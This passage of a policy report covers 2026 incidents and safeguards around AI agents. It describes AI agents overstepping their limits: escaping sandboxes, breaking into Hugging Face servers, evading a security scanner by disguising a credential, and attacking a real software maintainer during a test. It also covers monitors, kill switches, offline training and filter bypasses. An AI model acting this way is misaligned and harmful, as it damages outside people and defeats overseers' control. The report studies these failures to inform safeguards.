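The other reason is that users made the connections. Someone who installs OpenClaw supplies the passwords, and the company that runs the model receives text and sends text back. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, the user can run everything at home without involving the company.

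A company that hosts a model can still train it to refuse certain requests, stop serving a customer, or halt an agent in the middle of a task. Shapira and colleagues found that Moonshot AI's service repeatedly cut off an agent's replies about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, with only an "unknown error". But those interruptions depended on the content of the text. To limit connections in the same way, a provider would have to work out from the conversation which accounts the agent has access to and what it may do with them.

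### Limits from employers, governments and the project

Organizations can forbid the software on computers they own. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employers also banned it from personal phones on the company network, while others only required prior approval. Several told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the ministries did not immediately respond to questions. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* also mentions public security advice from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a separate public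 warning from the central bank.

These restrictions depended on where people used the agent, not on which model it ran. China's national grading framework takes the same approach. At the same time, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent was rolling out its own version.

Australia gave advice instead. The day after the gym story broke, ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and have a person approve the agents' actions. Andrew might well have considered a gym booking low-risk and non-sensitive.

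An organisation can also allow the agent but add its own limits. United Nations University ran OpenClaw in hardened containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, and added its own sign-in system because it found that the software had none.

The project tightened its security considerably. It fixed authentication flaws and closed ways to escape its sandbox, the optional isolated environment for running code. Steinberger also announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check add-ons. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, blocks network installations that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It also hides passwords from the model and can confine the agent to one part of the file system. But TechSpot found that the sandbox was still off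 by default.

OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that users complained when they tightened restrictions on what the agent could access, but that looser restrictions risked security incidents. This limits what safe defaults can achieve, because the program is free for anyone to modify and users can turn off restrictions they find annoying.

### How much harm, and how much use

Serious harm looks rare relative to the amount of use, but nobody can calculate a rate because the numbers of users and victims are unknown. Victims are hard to count because a person whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with an add-on. Most of the individual cases of agents misbehaving that became public were nuisances, such as a flood of messages or a lost place in a queue.

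Raw counts of security reports exaggerate the danger. Between 10 January and 30 April the OpenClaw project received 1,309 reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reported as critical, it published only 14. The project was judging reports about its own software, so an outsider might have accepted more of them, but many were apparently about things the agent is supposed to do, such as running commands.

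Users describe benefits that are real and mostly modest. TechSpot found users who had the agent compare flights, tidy a media library, or watch an inbox and alert them only when something mattered. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that delegating work to agents left him more time to play with his three small children. People who had never written software used agents to contribute fixes to the project.

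A lot of this needs far less access than OpenClaw had by default. In OpenClaw's example of a simple set-up, the agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends an alert about homework. That takes permission to read one mailbox and message one person. The next example is harder to restrict. The user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and sends him the answer. This requires access to private data, incoming text from somebody else and a way to reply, which together make up the lethal trifecta.

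By August many people had moved to similar agents made by large companies, including ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout, which uses OpenClaw's code. For those users, a company again decides which connections to offer, though anyone who finds its choices too strict can still download OpenClaw.

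## How developers cut research models off from the live internet in 2026

OpenClaw's users decided what a model could reach, but while a model is in training, only its developer makes that decision. Until the summer of 2026, developers and testers often left models some route to the internet, because a model may need to install software, practise searching or work under the same conditions as a real attacker. Then, within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had interfered with outsiders' computers. OpenAI has described its response in detail, and by late October it was training its most capable models with no live internet connection.

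### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The agents worked in sandboxes, and many of them were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions by using an internal service for supplying software packages to post messages to one another and reach the internet.

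In July OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, which made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck searched for solutions online, pooled what they found, and broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also got into part of OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

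Much of this attacking did not help the agents cheat, because most of them already had the right answers. Some had read that the public version of the test also checks how a model arrived at its answer. They kept attacking to pass that check, although OpenAI's version did not include it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one internal team saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged the message board, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. The security team, which did not know what the other team had seen, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were online again. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials for the package service, and the next day its investigators connected this to a break-in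 that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed on 16 July.

The repair in early July closed the routes the security team knew about, but the agents found others within days. After that, OpenAI could hardly treat closing one gap as proof that the isolation worked.

The tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was then using on its public products and believes they would have prevented the break-in. It at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that OpenAI updates, now attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and still ranks it as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found.

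### The halt, the reviews and the August rules

OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. The company also locked away the parameters of the research model that had done most of the damage.

The reviewers applied a stricter isolation standard. Model-written code and any software that a model's output might compromise now had to run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI removed shared services that agents might exploit and reduced programs' permanent privileges. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

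At the time, OpenAI was also testing Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

The rules that OpenAI published on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), tie restrictions to particular levels of capability:

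| Model or work | Monitoring | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so | All reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools | Stronger sandbox wherever code from a model runs |
| Astra, after 7 August | All use with tools, including use outside training and tests | Strictest level |
| Models specialised in cybersecurity, and any other cyber-related work | As for the model's capability | Strictest level |

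The last row depends on the task as well as the model. A fairly weak model practising attacks on a test network goes into the same isolation as Astra. That makes sense after July, when the agents that left the test were already attacking software as part of the exercise.

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training and test run that used tools. Under the August rules, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text produced at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and the sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something of concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security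 boundary, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run.

The monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this figure varies a lot between workloads and does not count the delays. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

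Under these targets, a run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Another OpenAI model had recently gotten out of its sandbox in an hour.

### A model that staff lost access to and got back

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model and monitored what it did. According to OpenAI, its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

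One of its tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions required entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, found a way around the sandbox and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak was harmless and even helped the other contestants, but closing the submission could not make the method secret again, and the same would be true of a leaked password.

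In another case the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused staff access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it until the user reviews it. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating understates one case, in which the model issued a command to stop every program it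 had permission to stop on one machine, though the command timed out and had no effect.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had gone several weeks without seeing the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. It published this account on the day its investigators linked the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Limited access with close monitoring had worked where OpenAI used it, but the research runs that led to the break-in had no close monitoring that could stop them in time.

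### The September escape and the 35-second halt

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI published its new rules, an agent in training escaped containment again. While working on a task that involved searching, it found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that the company's kill switch had failed.

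OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it investigated the escape and added blocks in two independent layers.

The agent's questions to a chatbot did far less harm than the July break-in, and OpenAI responded much faster. In the earlier case, almost eight weeks passed after the first unauthorised connection before OpenAI decided to shut the tests down. In September, the alert came well within the 30-minute target, but the stop did not.

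In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research workloads. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores the result of a permission check, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output.

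The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a fast switch would not have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call looked at the alarm and let the test go on. OpenAI has therefore also automated part of the decision. If the monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls the security staff. By November the company was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, so its August distinction between Sol and Astra no longer mattered much for monitoring.

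### Training without a live connection

On 23 October OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) presented the change as a response to a series of incidents. Models that have to learn to search now practise on stored web pages.

Three barriers keep the models offline. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and controls at the edge of the network cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers with teams of its strongest models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to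 be separate.

A company is much better off finding such holes itself than hearing about them from Hugging Face. The findings also show why OpenAI wants more than one barrier. However, if the next model to train behind the barriers is more capable than the models that tested them, it may find holes they missed.

OpenAI gives several reasons for treating research more strictly than public use. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

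In late September, while training was still on pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to be as rigorous about AI as those industries are about their systems, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

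A safety case for an offline run might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that staff would soon know if it did, and that they could then stop it. In September, OpenAI's case would have failed on the first and third claims. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, so they apply to more than the sandbox, including whether teams tell each other what they have seen.

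### More connections after each review

By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moved from research to staff use, and another review before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold release.

After the first review, staff use the model for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal chat, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. Some tests recreate earlier coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Staff who use the company's coding agent must generally also let an automatic reviewer check potentially risky actions and send them back for approval.

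This is a form of staged deployment whose first stages take place inside the company. Staff use is the weak point. A model at that stage can reach systems that no customer's model can, including the code for OpenAI's products. OpenAI relies less on isolation there and more on the model's good behaviour, backed by monitoring, even though it believes good behaviour alone cannot yet prevent harm during research. The safety of staff use therefore depends heavily on how much can be learned from the tests between the two stages.

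### The British test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 July it began a routine test in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden answer. The Institute had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

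The agents went beyond the simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute counted 19 events. OpenAI (2026) reported that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved Anthropic's models. In one of its two events, Sol opened accounts with outside services and used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the set-up did not work. The Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It says no harm resulted.

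The Institute had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but had not explained what they could do on the open internet. It considers this omission a possible contributing cause. A charitable explanation is that the agents thought everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

The Institute later tested that explanation by replaying the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Confusion about what was real therefore cannot explain much of the behaviour. The result also suggests that a warning in the instructions is a poor substitute for removing internet access.

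Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company has since removed live internet access from its own evaluations.

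Misunderstanding better explains an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the American congressman Ted Lieu, describes a similar incident in which a Meta model in development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access. Somebody has to check that an offline test is offline, preferably by trying to reach the internet from inside it.

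### What offline tests miss

The Institute had good reason to leave internet access on, because a model's score depends partly on the tools it can use. A developer that chooses safeguards based on an offline test score may choose too few. Testers can put likely tools and pages into the sandbox beforehand, but they have to guess what the model will look for, and a very capable model may look for something they did not anticipate.

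Stored pages also don't respond to what a model does. A model can read a saved copy of a software project's website, but it cannot open an account there or wear down a tired volunteer with messages from invented users. The Institute would probably not have seen Claude Mythos 5 do this in an offline test unless someone had thought to simulate the volunteer.

Once testers know about a behaviour, they can often recreate it safely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and surrounded them with decoys, simulated systems that a model might attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests that imitated the original exercise, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised the decoys, and the test was designed to detect a behaviour that OpenAI already knew was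 possible. In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

A model must connect to the live internet at some point if it is to be useful online. OpenAI has moved that first connection from research to staff use, when the model has finished more of its safety training and passed a review. This trade-off looks right for hacking tests in particular, because testers often run them with the safeguards turned down, and the people at risk, such as the maintainer of a software project, never agreed to take part.

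### Planned stages or reactions?

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. It had a fair argument, because it had already committed in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines the High and Critical levels, to pause development if a model became Critical and work out further protections. When Astra's scores came close to that level, the company paused the work that lacked those protections.

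However, the first halt came in July, before OpenAI had reached any such conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions that, earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company had slowed its testing to improve security. The framework would not have required the July halt, because it requires safeguards during development only for models classed as Critical, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were below that level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, the research model behind most of the break-in was about the same size, and Astra is the first model the company has classed as Critical.

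Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for the slowdown. He told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi. A threshold for hacking ability does not measure misalignment. A model that can hack but stays within its instructions needs less isolation than an equally skilled one that tries to escape. OpenAI conceded in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

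The later measures also followed failures closely. OpenAI added network blocks after an agent found a gap in the network settings, and a central halt after taking hours to stop a run. Safety rules in other industries often develop this way. CrowdStrike, for example, began releasing its pattern files in stages only after the outage of July 2024. The drawback is that such rules work best against a repeat of the last accident. OpenAI had strengthened its isolation and monitoring in August, but learned only from September's escape that it could not stop a run quickly.

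The sequence of reviews is the most forward-looking part of the system because it applies to models that have not yet caused any trouble. The closest trial of this idea so far is Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and its release because of test results, without any incident involving the model. But OpenAI made that decision less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and it might have acted more slowly without such a recent incident.

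## Claude Mythos: release in stages while defenders prepare

On 7 April 2026, four months before OpenAI paused work on Astra, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said that, because of the model's hacking ability, it did not plan to make it generally available. Selected organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with filters on its most dangerous skills. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme, meaning that defenders get a capability before attackers do.

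### Who could use what

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other AI developers to build models with the same ability soon, and some of them to be careless with it.

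The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the two groups a combined total of up to $100 million in usage credits. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's consent.

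| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they could use | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, some in power, water and health care | Mythos Preview | The same |
| 9 June | Everyone | Fable 5, with a weaker model answering sensitive requests | General work |
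| 9 June | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking filters | Cyberdefence |
| 21 August | Business customers of the scanning tool Claude Security | Lists of flaws and suggested patches from Mythos 5 | Checking their own code |
| 6 October | Verified security professionals, in three tiers | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with fewer filters in higher tiers | Defence, and authorised attacks in the higher tiers |

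Anthropic expanded the project in June, pointing to the flaws that the first partners had found. It chose the new organisations by how much harm an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

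The evidence for the general release a week later was about Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to get around them. In a separate programme, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive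 enough to catch.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Only a week later, on 9 June, it said that it had. The change may reflect final test results that arrived that week, but Anthropic's announcements had not said what score the safeguards needed, so outsiders could not check whether they had reached it.

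Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June. In the meantime, defenders had also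 lost access to Mythos 5, although the complaint was about Fable 5.

### A threshold that depends on the defenders

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, but the idea behind Glasswing is that when to release a model also depends on how well others can defend themselves. A model that finds flaws in hospital software does little damage if the hospitals have already fixed them. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release at first but acceptable a year later, even if its test scores haven't changed.

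Suppose defenders use a new model to find a flaw in the software that controls pumps, and it takes six months for the vendor to write a fix and every waterworks to install it. Attackers with the same model need one month to find the flaw and build an attack.

- If both sides get the model on the same day, the waterworks are exposed for five months.
- If attackers get it three months later, the exposure falls to two months.
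- If attackers get it three months later and the repair takes only three months, there is no exposure at all.

A head start therefore helps defenders little unless they can make repairs before it ends. Filters like Fable 5's also delay attackers, but only until someone gets past them.

Anthropic followed this rule only in part. It restricted Mythos Preview because the world was not ready, but it justified releasing Fable 5 by the strength of the filters, without claiming that defenders had caught up. This is consistent as long as the filters work, because the public then never receives the dangerous skills. If they fail, how secure the world's software is matters again, and in June most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software had still not been fixed.

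OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 by giving everyone the weaker versions first. Anthropic instead gave a few people access to Claude Mythos's full abilities first. It could also withdraw that access, as it had to in June, whereas OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies of GPT-2.

### Was the ability really new?

When a company says its own model is too dangerous to release, it is also advertising the model, so independent measurements matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute, found the model more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

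The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

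The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in searching lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

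Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If a model is unusually good at turning known flaws into attacks, the most dangerous period may be the weeks after a fix comes out, when many organisations have not installed it. Giving defenders early access to the model helps them produce the fix, but it does not help organisations such as small hospitals install it any faster.

### What defenders got done

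Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source software was harder, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

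In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic's explanation for withholding them is reasonable, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this secrecy has made outsiders rely heavily on the company's own totals.

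Those totals now cover a longer period. On the mailing list for open-source security, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Flaws of any severity in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
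| Share patched | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share that had been patched doubled. The true number of unpatched flaws is somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 of the November reports went out without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. However, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had come through that route, so many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

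Companies repaired their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out, customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs held defenders back more than a shortage of powerful models. Anthropic has shifted some of its support accordingly, and in August it set up a $35 million credit fund for organisations that help secure open-source software.

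### When open-weight models catch up

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without filters. An open-weight model would give them one for good.

In tests reported in July, AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four and five months before them on narrow hacking tasks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On longer simulated attacks the gap was about seven months, The Decoder reported, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because those tests had fewer scenarios. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

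If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. That is probably too early, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open-weight models keep following the trend four to seven months behind, they would match it 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's interval is wide enough that these dates could shift by several months either way. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, a range that also ends in June 2027.

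Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting access to Mythos was already pointless. He read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep abilities like Mythos's away from malicious users any longer. He seems right about the long run, but a delay of a few months has some value if people use it to make repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes, for example, will still be in place when comparable open-weight models arrive.

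Rival companies can also shorten the head start. In AISI's summer tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Mythos 5 on a long simulated attack. A competitor's hosted model is less of a problem than an open-weight one, but Anthropic doesn't control how well the competitor filters requests.

### Large companies and small waterworks

Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect favours large organisations almost by definition. A town waterworks with 20,000 customers would never qualify. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the approval process and the price have widened the divide between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity.

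There is a good argument for starting with the large software companies. Waterworks run Windows or Linux, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix can protect them too, though they may take years to install the update. It won't protect an old pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives people who verify their identity a model with fewer restrictions on defensive work, but still forbids them to create malware or test systems without authorisation. In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI added tiers to the programme, the highest of which gave access to a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with the release of Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity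 in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against confining such models to a very small number of partners, because attackers already have useful tools and will not wait. It called for stricter vetting and monitoring as models become more powerful or permissive.

In the same plan, OpenAI conceded that many small hospitals and water utilities cannot run these models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security companies and industry bodies that already look after their systems. In June it began letting vetted security companies use GPT-5.5 on behalf of customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This looks more promising for a water utility than having its own account, since the utility may not employ anyone who could judge the results.

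Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have since become more similar. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), even an individual researcher can apply for the lowest of the three tiers, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic recommends that tier for most operators of critical infrastructure. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids by attacking them, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. It is hard to say whose approach prevented more harm, because GPT-5.5 was much worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, which made it less risky for OpenAI to grant wider access in the spring.

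### A date or a measurement?

Anthropic set no end date for the restricted stage and did not publish a level of defence that would end it. It promised only to report its findings within 90 days, and it released Fable 5 before that deadline.

A fixed date is easy to understand and gives software companies a deadline, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made repairs. Waiting for a measured state of defence could address this, but the result depends heavily on the measure chosen. The dashboard shows that open-source software became safer between May and November if judged by the share of flaws patched, but more dangerous if judged by the number of known flaws still open. A developer eager to release could also raise the share by reporting fewer flaws. Neither figure counts how many computers have the patch installed, though a patch protects a hospital only once it is installed there.

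Waiting for defenders to reach a required level can also delay release for too long. If they never reach it, the restriction stays in place until an open-weight model makes it pointless, and the public will have gone without the model for nothing. A sensible compromise would be to release the model when a body independent of the developer finds that organisations have installed most of the serious patches, or shortly before open-weight models are likely to catch up, whichever comes first. That would require better forecasts of when open-weight models will catch up than anyone has now.

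### Limits on users and limits on connections

Glasswing mainly limits who may use a model, while OpenAI's offline training limits what a model can reach, whoever is running it. Fable 5's filters screen requests by subject, so asking the model to pay a bill will not trigger them, even if the user has connected it to an email account and a bank account.

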